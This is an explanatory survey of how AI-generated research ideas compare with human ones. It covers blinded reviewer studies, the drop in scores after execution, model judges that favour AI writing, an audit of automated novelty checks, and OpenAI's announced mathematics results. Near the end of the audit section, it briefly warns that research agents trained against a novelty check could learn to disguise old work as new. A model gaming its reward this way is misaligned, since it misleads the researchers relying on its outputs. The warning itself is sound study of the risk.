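The AI Scientist's workshop papers were not matched with human papers on the same topics, so we can't tell from their scores how reviewers would have rated a person's ideas. In a blinded comparison, judges score ideas from people and an AI without knowing which are which. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reported the first large comparison of this kind, in which judges rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones. When the same team later had researchers carry out some of the ideas, the AI's lead disappeared. Both studies used a generator built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and current models may do better.

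### Forty-nine ideas from each source

Si and colleagues recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing through Slack groups, social media and a conference. Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. Each writer had ten days to produce one proposal and received $300 for it. The five best proposals earned another $1,000.

Every idea had to be about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. Such projects need little computing power. The human writers chose from seven topics, including coding, mathematics and social bias, and the team generated an AI proposal on the same topic as each human one. Without this matching, the judges might have favored one side because they preferred its topics.

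The generator searched for related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were not near-duplicates. It then ranked the ideas by comparing them in pairs. The judges saw proposals from three groups of 49:

- **Human:** one proposal from each writer.
- **AI:** the proposals that the generator ranked highest.
- **AI, chosen by a person:** proposals that Chenglei Si picked by hand from the generator's output. Seventeen were also in the AI group.

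All the proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in the same style, and Si checked that the content of the human proposals had not changed. In a small test, experts who tried to guess the source of the rewritten proposals were right half the time, no better than chance. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

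Each proposal received two to four reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. These are the averages per idea:

| | Human | AI | AI, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways. The first test counted every review separately, which overstates the evidence because several reviews can be of the same idea. The second averaged the reviews of each idea. The third calculated how much higher each reviewer scored AI ideas than human ones, so that lenient reviewers could not distort the result. The AI group scored higher on novelty by 0.80, 0.76 and 0.94 points respectively, and the difference was statistically significant in all three tests. The small difference in feasibility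 was not significant in any of them.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore compared ordinary human ideas with the AI ideas that the generator ranked highest out of thousands.

The reviewers also agreed very little with one another. When Si and colleagues randomly split them into two halves, the halves' rankings of the best and worst ideas matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Such noise makes a real difference harder to detect but does not favour either the human or the AI ideas. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to an earlier paper to explain why an idea was not new, but the reviewers still missed at least one of the copies that Gupta and Pruthi's experts later found.

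### After a hundred hours of work

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 43 researchers each carried out one idea, with 19 human ideas and 24 from the AI. The team assigned the ideas at random within topics the researchers had chosen. Each researcher had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe them in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, 113 on a human idea and 94 on an AI one. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

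| | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the human ideas ended with higher scores on every one. The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is much weaker than the evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, because none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once.

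The scores fell partly because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Some AI proposals also promised more than anyone could deliver in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI projects had this kind of change, but excluding them did not alter the conclusions. Poorer work on the AI ideas is also unlikely to explain the drop, because reviewers gave the AI and human projects nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

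The drop in novelty scores is odd, because whether somebody has already published a method does not depend on whether it works. The first reviewers may have given high novelty scores to ideas that excited them, since their novelty and excitement scores had a correlation of 0.72. Or the later reviewers may have recognised more earlier work, because they read a full paper and spent 53 minutes on each review instead of 32. Under either explanation, the original novelty scores were a poor measure of whether the ideas were new.

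### Studies with newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison with a leading model from 2026. The closest study in the sciences is *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026). Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Four senior physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

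The averages were equal, but the results varied widely between projects. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was weak. The study used models from mid-2025. People had supplied all the ideas, so the study compared planning rather than novelty.

*Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* includes 160 ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.2, and 148 from seven doctoral students. But the students had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, and some had to write as many as thirty ideas. Beating them would be weak evidence that a model can match researchers working under normal conditions. Other recent studies compare AI systems with one another. For example, *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports that blinded experts preferred its system's ideas to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

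### Philosophy and alignment theory

There seems to be no blinded comparison of original work by people and by 2026 models in fields where neither proof nor experiment can settle most questions, such as philosophy and alignment theory (the conceptual side of research on making AI systems do what people intend).

The closest study tested earlier models on set questions. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked philosophy students and scholars, initially sixteen, to rate anonymous answers each year. Philosophy professors wrote some of the answers, and an OpenAI model wrote others.

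| Year | Model | AI answers (out of 5) | Professors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

Three of the six criteria were accuracy, clarity and coherence, so an answer could score well without a new idea. Philosophers including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves are now judging original essays for the *AI Philosophy Competition*, with results due at the end of January 2027. Every entry must be mainly AI-generated, so the competition has no human essays for comparison.

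The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains that conceptual work is hard to judge because the main check on it is that "humans think about it". Empirical alignment research is more like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic could use safety benchmarks to show that a method from its AI agents did better than ideas from experienced researchers. There is no comparable benchmark for a new argument about what counts as deception. Conceptual fields therefore most need a panel of judges, even though its verdicts are hardest to check there.

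### Why judges should not know the source

Experiments on other kinds of writing show that telling readers whether a human or an AI wrote a text can change how they rate it. In 2023, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline found that readers who did not know the source of advertising and campaign texts preferred those written by AI to those written by human experts. Telling readers that a human expert had written a text raised its score, while telling them that an AI had written it made no difference. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that readers rated poems lower when told that the poet was an AI rather than a person. Neither study tested experts on research ideas, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

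In interviews for the study by Meng and colleagues, philosophers said that AI lacked originality and depth, and by 2025 their objections had become more principled. Yet that same year they gave the AI's anonymous answers higher scores than the professors'. If they had known who wrote each answer, their opinions could easily have affected the scores.

A judge can also have a theoretical reason to mark AI work down. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) explain in *Creativity Reconsidered* that many philosophers think creativity requires conscious intention. On this view, someone who knocks over paint that happens to form a beautiful picture has not been creative. Pearson and colleagues reject the requirement, but a judge who accepts it might give an AI's idea a low creativity score whatever its content.

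In a post quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that an expert's decision to write a text is itself evidence that the view deserves attention. This is a good reason to consider authorship when deciding what to read. It matters less for a panel that has already agreed to read everything. However, a judge who cannot fully assess a difficult argument still loses some evidence when the author is hidden.

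### What gives the source away

Removing names is not enough to hide whether a person or an AI wrote a research plan. The physicists in the study by Liu and colleagues correctly identified the source of 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, even though all the plans shared a template and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", had no citations or gave round numbers for its timeline. They took specific references and odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs" as signs of a human author.

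If these reviewers had added one point to every plan they believed was human, human plans would have gained 0.72 points on average and AI plans 0.21, because reviewers mistook 21% of the AI plans for human work. The difference is 0.51, so blinding would have removed only about half of the one-point bias. Asking judges to guess an idea's source after they score it shows how large this problem is.

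Rewriting removes some clues to who wrote a plan, but others are part of the content. For example, a precise measurement range may reveal that a specialist wrote the plan, but it is also a legitimate reason to score the plan higher. Length is easier to control. A strict word limit would have avoided a problem in Si's study, where the AI proposals were almost a third longer than the human ones and nobody knows whether the extra detail helped their scores.

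A judge may also recognise a colleague's idea. Si's team reduced this risk by not giving reviewers proposals from their own institution. Judges can also favour an unfamiliar proposal because it resembles their own work. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged AI ideas derived from their own papers and favoured the ideas most like their own. If one side's ideas are closer to the judges' own work, that side will have an advantage however well the study hides the source.

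### When models do the judging

Using language models as judges would make these comparisons much cheaper. Liu and colleagues gave the same 32 plans to Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Both scored the human plans about as the physicists had, but scored the AI plans roughly a point higher than the physicists had, at 4.47 and 4.41. They preferred the AI plans in all eight projects. Both also identified the source of every plan correctly, but the gap remained when a model scored the plans before being asked about their source. Neither judge favoured its own maker's model, so they seem to generally prefer the way AI systems write.

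Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found a similar preference when they compared research questions. They gave models the earlier papers that a published computer science paper had built on and asked for five new questions. Two experts and two models then judged 50 pairs, each made up of GPT-5.5's best question and the one the published paper had pursued, and chose the less obvious question without knowing which was which.

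| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the published paper's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 19 | 28 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26 | 9 | 15 |

The two experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. They agreed with each other on only 60% of the pairs, but both leaned the opposite way from the models. The comparison was not entirely fair to GPT-5.5, because Sinhahajari and colleagues had used a model to reconstruct the published papers' questions from the finished work, and had drawn on frequently cited papers, which the experts may have recognised.

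*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ratings of AI-generated research ideas with what researchers later published. Llama 3.3 generated 200 ideas, half of them with the help of papers from before June 2023. Jiang then searched for similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by its most successful match, based on citations and whether the paper had appeared at a leading conference. Ideas with no match scored zero. The judge, Qwen3-32B, rated both halves nearly the same overall, but the ideas that drew on earlier papers scored 2.5 times as high on Jiang's measure. Within that half, the ideas that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). The correlation in the other half was not significant.

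The result suggests that a high novelty rating from this judge is a poor guide to which ideas researchers will take up. In one typical failure, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a broad "game-theoretic framework" for aligning groups of AI agents that matched no later paper. This does not show that the judge gave higher ratings to less novel ideas, because an idea scores on Jiang's measure only if other people soon had it too, and one so unusual that nobody pursued it scores zero. Llama's training data also ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so the model may have seen some of the papers it seemed to anticipate.

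Model judges did better in other studies. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the scores of the best three model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the average of two experts' scores, while the two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs of AI-written reports. The judges in both studies could still be strongly biased towards AI writing, because they saw only AI work. A judge that added a point to every AI proposal would still rank the proposals correctly against one another.

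A model's agreement with experts also looks better when the experts are inconsistent. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had researchers discuss their disagreements over AI safety proposals and kept only the verdicts they felt strongly about. On the resulting 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred one 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

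### A worked design for a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its research agent has more novel ideas than specialists do. It could run the comparison like this:

1. **Match the items.** Choose 30 research questions. For each one, a specialist and the agent receive the same background papers, template and word limit. Both may draft as many ideas as they like in the time allowed, and each submits one. This gives 60 proposals.
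2. **Even out the style.** One model rewrites every proposal, and somebody who will not be a judge checks that the content is unchanged. A few outside experts then try to guess the sources. If they do much better than chance, the rewriting needs more work.
3. **Search for prior art before scoring.** A specialist who does not know the sources spends the same amount of time on each proposal, looking for the closest earlier work under any name. Judges receive what the specialist finds. A proposal that matches a published method gets the lowest novelty score. Dropping it instead would hide the fact that one side had copied more.
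4. **Use four judges per proposal.** Judges see a random mix from both sides and never both answers to the same question. They score novelty and feasibility separately, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends, and guess the source only at the end. If the scoring takes several weeks, the judges rate one proposal again in each round, as in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), to reveal any change in their standards.
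5. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The laboratory averages the four novelty scores for each proposal, subtracts the specialist's average from the agent's for each question, and tests whether the mean difference is zero.

The comparison uses four judges because one judge's score is mostly noise. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.26 between the novelty scores of randomly split halves of Si's reviewers, with one or two reviewers in each half. If that is roughly the reliability of one judge, the standard formula gives a reliability of (4 × 0.26) / (1 + 3 × 0.26) = 0.58 for the average of four, which is still modest but more than twice as high.

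The number of questions depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. In Si's 2024 study, the standard deviation of the novelty scores was 1.26 for human ideas and 1.39 for AI ideas. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.26² + 1.39²) / d²

proposals. For a difference of one point, n is 27.6, so 28 questions would be enough and 30 leaves a small margin. Detecting half a point would take 111. The formula treats the two sides as unrelated, so the matching should help if some questions produce better ideas from both sides. Four judges should also reduce the noise, since Si's ideas had only two to four reviews each.

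At 32 minutes per review, the average in Si's study, 240 reviews would take 128 hours. Carrying out the ideas takes far longer, about 4,400 hours for the 43 projects in the follow-up. A laboratory in an experimental field could still carry out the ideas in a few pairs chosen at random. It should not pick only the highest-scoring ideas, because their scores are partly luck and would probably fall on a second review even if nobody had done any experiments.

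## An audit of automated novelty checks

A specialist can search for prior art behind 60 proposals, but not behind the thousands of ideas that a research agent can write. Most agents therefore include an automated novelty check, which compares each idea with earlier papers and passes or rejects it. A check can fail by passing a copied idea or by rejecting a new one, which is called a false alarm. False alarms are easy to overlook because rejected ideas usually aren't tested or read by a person.

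Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured how often seven existing checks make each error, then did the same for CLAIMNOV, a check they designed.

### Four kinds of test idea

Every check received a title, a description of 150 to 400 words and a fixed pool of earlier papers to search. The checks that used a language model all had Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

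| Test ideas | Number | What a good check does |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers disguised as new proposals | 380 | Rejects them and names the source |
| Papers with one contribution that a reviewer disputed | 160 | Names the earlier paper, but doesn't reject the whole proposal for one old part |
| AI-generated ideas that researchers later realised | 400 | Passes them |
| Hybrids, which add one old contribution to a later-realised idea | 100 | Passes them and names the source of the old part |

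The disguises were based on spotlight papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The papers first appeared after March 2026, so Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ends in January, could not have seen them in training. A model rewrote each paper as a proposal in four ways. The mildest version only changed "we did" to "we will", and the second paraphrased everything. The third gave the work a new motivation and dropped the method's name, much as the hospital example presented exponential smoothing as "residual echo". The fourth started from a different theoretical position, so that a hurried reader would take it for unrelated work. Ninety-five papers had usable pools, giving 380 disguises.

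The later-realised ideas came from a pool of 3,000 that a model wrote based on 30 recent papers. A second model listed the contributions in each idea and compared them with the closest papers from before and after March 2026. An idea qualified if the later papers contained at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers contained none. Liu and colleagues drew 400 of the 407 ideas that qualified.

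### Taking away the source paper

A check that rejected everything would catch all 380 disguises. To detect such a check, Liu and colleagues ran each proposal again after removing its source from the pool. The proposal's topic, wording and quality stay the same, so a change in the verdict almost certainly comes from the paper's removal. With its source gone, the proposal is new relative to the pool, so a rejection on the second run is a false alarm.

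| Check | When it rejects an idea | Disguises caught (of 380) | Still rejected without the source | False alarms on later-realised ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | Originality rating of 3 out of 5 or lower | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| Si's generator | Any one of the five closest papers has the same problem and approach | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | The model decides that it is not new, or reaches no decision in ten rounds | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
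| AI Scientist, version 2 | The model fails it after reading related papers | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | The model finds a nearly identical paper | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | Enough words overlap with one paper | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | Its average score against eight papers is zero or less | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| CLAIMNOV | The model finds one paper that does substantially the same thing | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

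The check from Si's generator has a perfect score in the first column of results, but it rejected only 21 fewer proposals when their sources were absent. Its rule makes false alarms likely because each new idea has to pass five separate comparisons. If each comparison wrongly found a match 47% of the time, independently of the others, the check would reject 96% of new ideas (1 − 0.53⁵).

ScholarEval has the opposite problem. It averages its scores, so seven papers that differ from the idea can outweigh one that is identical. ARC compares only words, and it caught only the mildest disguises. Some of the poor results also reflect the pass marks that Liu and colleagues had to set for ResearchAgent and ScholarEval, which give scores without one. With the best possible pass mark, ScholarEval would have caught 359 disguises and raised false alarms on 29.5% of the later-realised ideas.

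The first AI Scientist rejected more than half of the later-realised ideas in this audit, although it had labelled every idea "novel" when Beel and colleagues tested it. The two tests used different judge models and different searches. Beel's team let the system query Semantic Scholar, whereas in the audit it searched a small pool of closely related work. The same rule can probably be too lenient when the search returns little and too strict when every result looks similar.

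CoI-Agent did nearly as well as CLAIMNOV, and the audit doesn't establish which is better. Fourteen of CoI-Agent's 15 false alarms and four of CLAIMNOV's six involved ideas generated from the same starting paper. After Liu and colleagues accounted for this clustering, the difference between the two checks was not statistically significant.

### How CLAIMNOV works

CLAIMNOV compares the separate contributions in a proposal before it judges the whole.

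1. **Extraction.** A small model lists the proposal's claims, usually two or three. It labels each one as a problem, a method, a resource such as a dataset, or a result. It has already done the same for every paper in the pool.
2. **Retrieval.** For each claim, the program finds the most similar claims of the same type in the pool, with at most one from each paper. It takes between 10 and 40, depending on the size of the pool.
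3. **Coverage.** The small model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) through 3 (partly covered, with important differences) to 5 (fully covered). The program converts the level to a number e between 0 and 1 with the formula e = (level − 1)/4.
4. **Rank-discounted mean.** The program sorts these numbers from highest to lowest and averages them, giving each one half the weight of the one before.
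5. **Weighting.** It averages the novelty of the claims, with a weight of 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.
6. **Verdict.** Sonnet 4.6 reads the claims, their closest matches and the abstracts of the matching papers. It rejects the proposal if one paper addresses substantially the same core problem with the same core approach, and it names that paper.

Suppose a claim has three matches, at levels 5, 3 and 2. These become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the mean is

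coverage = (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75

The claim's novelty is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

With ten matches, the same formula can understate the coverage of a copied claim. If one paper covers the claim completely and the other nine are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.50, although one earlier paper is enough to show that the claim is old. The final judge can correct this because it receives the individual matches as well as the average.

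One of the disguised papers, on reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error), shows the correction at work. Its two method claims had novelty 0.39 each, its result 0.38 and its problem 0.75. The weighted average is

(0.2 × 0.39 + 0.2 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 1.1 = 0.52

Although that score alone suggests a partly new idea, the judge rejected the proposal because a single paper covered three of the four claims at level 4. When Liu and colleagues removed that paper from the pool, the proposal passed.

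They also tested CLAIMNOV without each of its parts. When the judge read the eight closest abstracts instead of the matched claims, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%. When the judge could reject a proposal solely because its central claim was old, CLAIMNOV caught all 380 disguises but also rejected 56.8% of the later-realised ideas. Most research builds on something old, so a check that rejects every proposal with an old part will reject much good work.

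The final rule resembles the novelty test in patent law, but CLAIMNOV has no equivalent of the non-obviousness test. It could pass a routine combination of two well-known methods if nobody had published that exact combination.

### What a rejection is worth

How far to trust a rejection depends on the share of old ideas among those that the check sees. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 ideas and 30% of them are old. That share is realistic, because a model matched 837 of the 3,000 ideas generated for the audit (28%) to an earlier paper. If each check performs as it did in the audit, the rejections look like this:

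| Check | Old ideas rejected (of 3,000) | New ideas rejected (of 7,000) | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIMNOV | 2,897 | 105 | 97% |
| CoI-Agent | 2,905 | 266 | 92% |
| Si's generator | 3,000 | 6,720 | 31% |

Before the check, the chance that an idea is old is 30%. A rejection by the check from Si's generator raises that to only 31%, so a rejection provides almost no information, even though the check catches every copy.

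The figure for CLAIMNOV assumes that old ideas are as easy to catch in practice as the disguises, but other evidence in the audit suggests they are harder to catch. CLAIMNOV rejected only 72 (18%) of 407 generated ideas that a model had matched to an existing paper. Each disguise preserved all the main contributions of one abstract, whereas an agent that unknowingly repeats earlier work will often add or change something, which makes the match less complete.

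At a catch rate of 18%, CLAIMNOV would reject only about 530 of the 3,000 old ideas. About 83% of its rejections would still be right, but old ideas would make up 26% of those that passed, down only slightly from 30% before the check.

Some of those 407 matches were probably wrong, which would make 18% too low. Human annotators looked at 15 such ideas and agreed that nine were old. A version of CLAIMNOV that always compares ten claims rejected only one of those nine. The judge that read abstracts without the matched claims rejected seven, along with three of the six that the annotators considered new. The sample is small, but the results suggest that CLAIMNOV avoids false alarms partly by accepting natural repetitions as new.

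The labels for new ideas are uncertain as well. Annotators examined 45 of the later-realised ideas and judged only 28 new relative to the pool. CLAIMNOV had rejected two of the 45, and the annotators judged both new. Using GPT-5 instead of Claude Opus 4.6 to label the ideas barely changed the false-alarm rate, but two models can make the same mistake. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the ideas and the disguises that it later judged, and models sometimes favour their own writing.

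### Finding the right paper

A rejection is more useful if it names the earlier paper, because a person can then compare the two. CLAIMNOV named the earlier paper for nearly every disguise it caught. For the 160 disputed claims, however, it ranked the reviewer's paper first only 21% of the time. Simply choosing the paper whose text was most similar to the whole proposal identified the reviewer's paper 37% of the time.

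CLAIMNOV often failed at its first step, extracting the claim in dispute. It extracted a claim of the right type in only 12 of the 39 disputes about a resource. Some of the expected answers were also wrong. Annotators checked 100 of the disputes and found only 40 in which the reviewer was questioning the paper's novelty and the dataset listed the right earlier paper.

CLAIMNOV passed 91 of the 100 hybrids, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent, 18 for the first AI Scientist and none for the check from Si's generator. But it ranked the source of the added contribution first in only 25 cases, while a keyword ranking did so in 74. A laboratory could therefore use CLAIMNOV to judge novelty and a keyword ranking to suggest which papers a person should read.

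The audit gave each check an easier search than it would face in practice. The pools held at most 20 papers for disguises and 400 for generated ideas, while a real search covers millions. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools for 40 papers to about 200, CLAIMNOV caught 28 of the hardest disguises instead of 35. The test ideas were also all about AI, and the weights reflect what counts as a contribution in that field. They give a result only three-quarters of the weight of a problem, which a mathematician would probably not do.

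Liu and colleagues suggest using a check like CLAIMNOV as a reward when training research agents. Jiang warns that optimising idea generators for an AI judge's scores may produce ideas that sound impressive but are empty. Rewarding agents for passing CLAIMNOV could also teach them to disguise old work as new, since some of the best-disguised old work already passes.

### The wording of the question

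Many research agents ask a language model whether an idea is new. The answer can depend heavily on how they ask. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of ideas to judge. Each pair contained a paper that conference reviewers agreed was original and an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from only the name of a research area.

One prompt told the judge that reviewers had found one of the two ideas in each pair novel, and asked which. Another asked only which idea was novel. Dropping the mention of reviewers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%. The changed verdicts reveal a problem even without the right answers, because two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right. CLAIMNOV seems more consistent. When Liu and colleagues reworded its final question, it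 had between six and eight false alarms on the 400 later-realised ideas.

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested open search, which the audit had left out. They let GPT-5.6 Sol search the web without limit for papers published before the conference deadline, and it scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89 with only five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost. Two specialised checks, including one from the second AI Scientist, did worse than the cheapest plain prompt.

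Reading more papers sometimes made a judge less accurate. In one case, a model correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". This is the same mistake as in the recombination argument.

These results don't contradict the audit, because the two studies test different things. A proposal passes the audit's test if no earlier paper in the pool does substantially the same thing. Sternlicht and colleagues ask whether an idea is original enough for a leading conference. That also depends on how much credit a small change deserves, which a search for matching papers can't determine.

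### Good reasons and poor grades

Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, tested that kind of judgment with RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022 and 2023. Each idea has a novelty grade from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on reviewers' scores. Seven models read each idea alongside an average of 25 related abstracts, then graded its novelty and explained the grade.

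The models' explanations were similar to the reviewers'. GPT-5's covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. The models rarely invented anything, but they wrote at length. For every 100 points that reviewers made about earlier work, GPT-5 added about 122 others that the related papers supported. A longer explanation is more likely to include whatever the reviewers mentioned, so the similarity partly reflects length.

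The models' grades were much worse. Schopf and Färber scored them with macro-averaged F1, which weights the five grades equally and runs from 0 to 100. GPT-5 scored highest, at 17.2, but choosing grades at random would score about 18. No model correctly identified any idea with a grade of 1, and most of the models' answers were 3 or 4.

Schopf and Färber take some comfort from the size of the errors, since the models' grades were off by only about one point on average. But this is also what a judge with no information could achieve. Of the 277 test ideas, 15 had a grade of 1, 60 had a 2, 87 had a 3, 81 had a 4 and 34 had a 5. Answering 3 every time would give an average error of

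(2 × 15 + 1 × 60 + 0 × 87 + 1 × 81 + 2 × 34) / 277 = 0.86

GPT-5's average error was 0.93. It could list the old and new parts of an idea but could not weigh them as the reviewers had. GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models may do better. The reviewers had also read the full papers, while the models saw only summaries.

*Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues, compared AI and reviewer assessments of 1,684 papers and found a similar gap. The models wrote clearly and identified the main contributions, but missed finer distinctions. General models tended to be too positive, while specialised ones could be too critical.

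*Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot* (Anajama, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a larger competition. Thirty teams tried to predict the novelty ratings that more than 41,000 experts gave to 37,480 papers, and an AI system that reads a paper's full text and references won. Anajama concludes that AI systems can be trusted to detect patterns of novelty, but the win doesn't show that, because even the best predictions may be far from the experts' ratings.

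### A fabricated paper

An early version of the Disruption & Novelty Indicator, built by the independent researcher Carlos Arleo, received a special mention in the competition. Between five and ten AI judges score a paper on several criteria, and fixed rules limit the result. Arleo reports in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?* that the system gave a fake paper 0.70, or "Moderately Novel", although the paper had invented units, applied physics equations to an unrelated field and contained no data.

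Arleo then added a screen for evidence and testable claims. The fake paper's score fell to 0.40, with a note identifying the invented units. This test covered only one paper, and Arleo has not yet compared the system's scores with experts' judgments.

The first score may have been literally correct, since a false idea can be new and presumably nobody had published this one before. The screen lowered the score because the paper was unsound, though it had found no prior art. Separate scores for soundness and novelty would be more useful, because a single low score could mean either that an idea is old or that it is wrong.

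### Measures based on citations

Older measures of novelty use citations instead of an AI judge. One type is based on unusual combinations of references. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* describes a 2025 version that considers every pair of journals in a paper's reference list and gives a high score to papers that connect distant fields. The score is available at publication, but it will be low for a new argument based on ordinary sources and high for a copy with an odd reference list. The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a work without citing its sources. It equals (a − b)/(a + b + c), where a is the number of later papers that cite only the work, b the number that cite both the work and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point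 out that a paper with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 0.33, though three citations are too few to call it a breakthrough. They also show that, in one dataset, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of "disruptive" papers, which suggests that the index partly reflects local citation habits. A common version counts five years of citations, as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) explains, so it can't be calculated on the day a company announces a discovery. Waiting may not help much, though. Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, compared several measures with researchers' assessments of 2,226 papers and found that measures requiring later citations or reuse had no clear advantage over those available at publication.

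## OpenAI's ten results and the papers they built on

Automated novelty checks help little with long proofs, where one borrowed step can sit among hundreds of others, so specialists still trace the sources of such proofs by hand. They had nearly 250 pages to work through after 1 August 2026, when OpenAI released mathematics by an internal version of Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra.

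OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems or groups of problems, in fields from sphere packing and group theory to quantum games and lattice cryptography. Three of the problems were Erdős's. Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each proof. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, or about $200 per result. The real cost per solved problem could be much higher, because the announcement calls the ten "a selection" and does not give the number of problems Astra tried and failed to solve.

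The announcement also described the problems as having had "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, mathematicians objected to that description, mostly because of two of the results.

### A group that permutations cannot imitate

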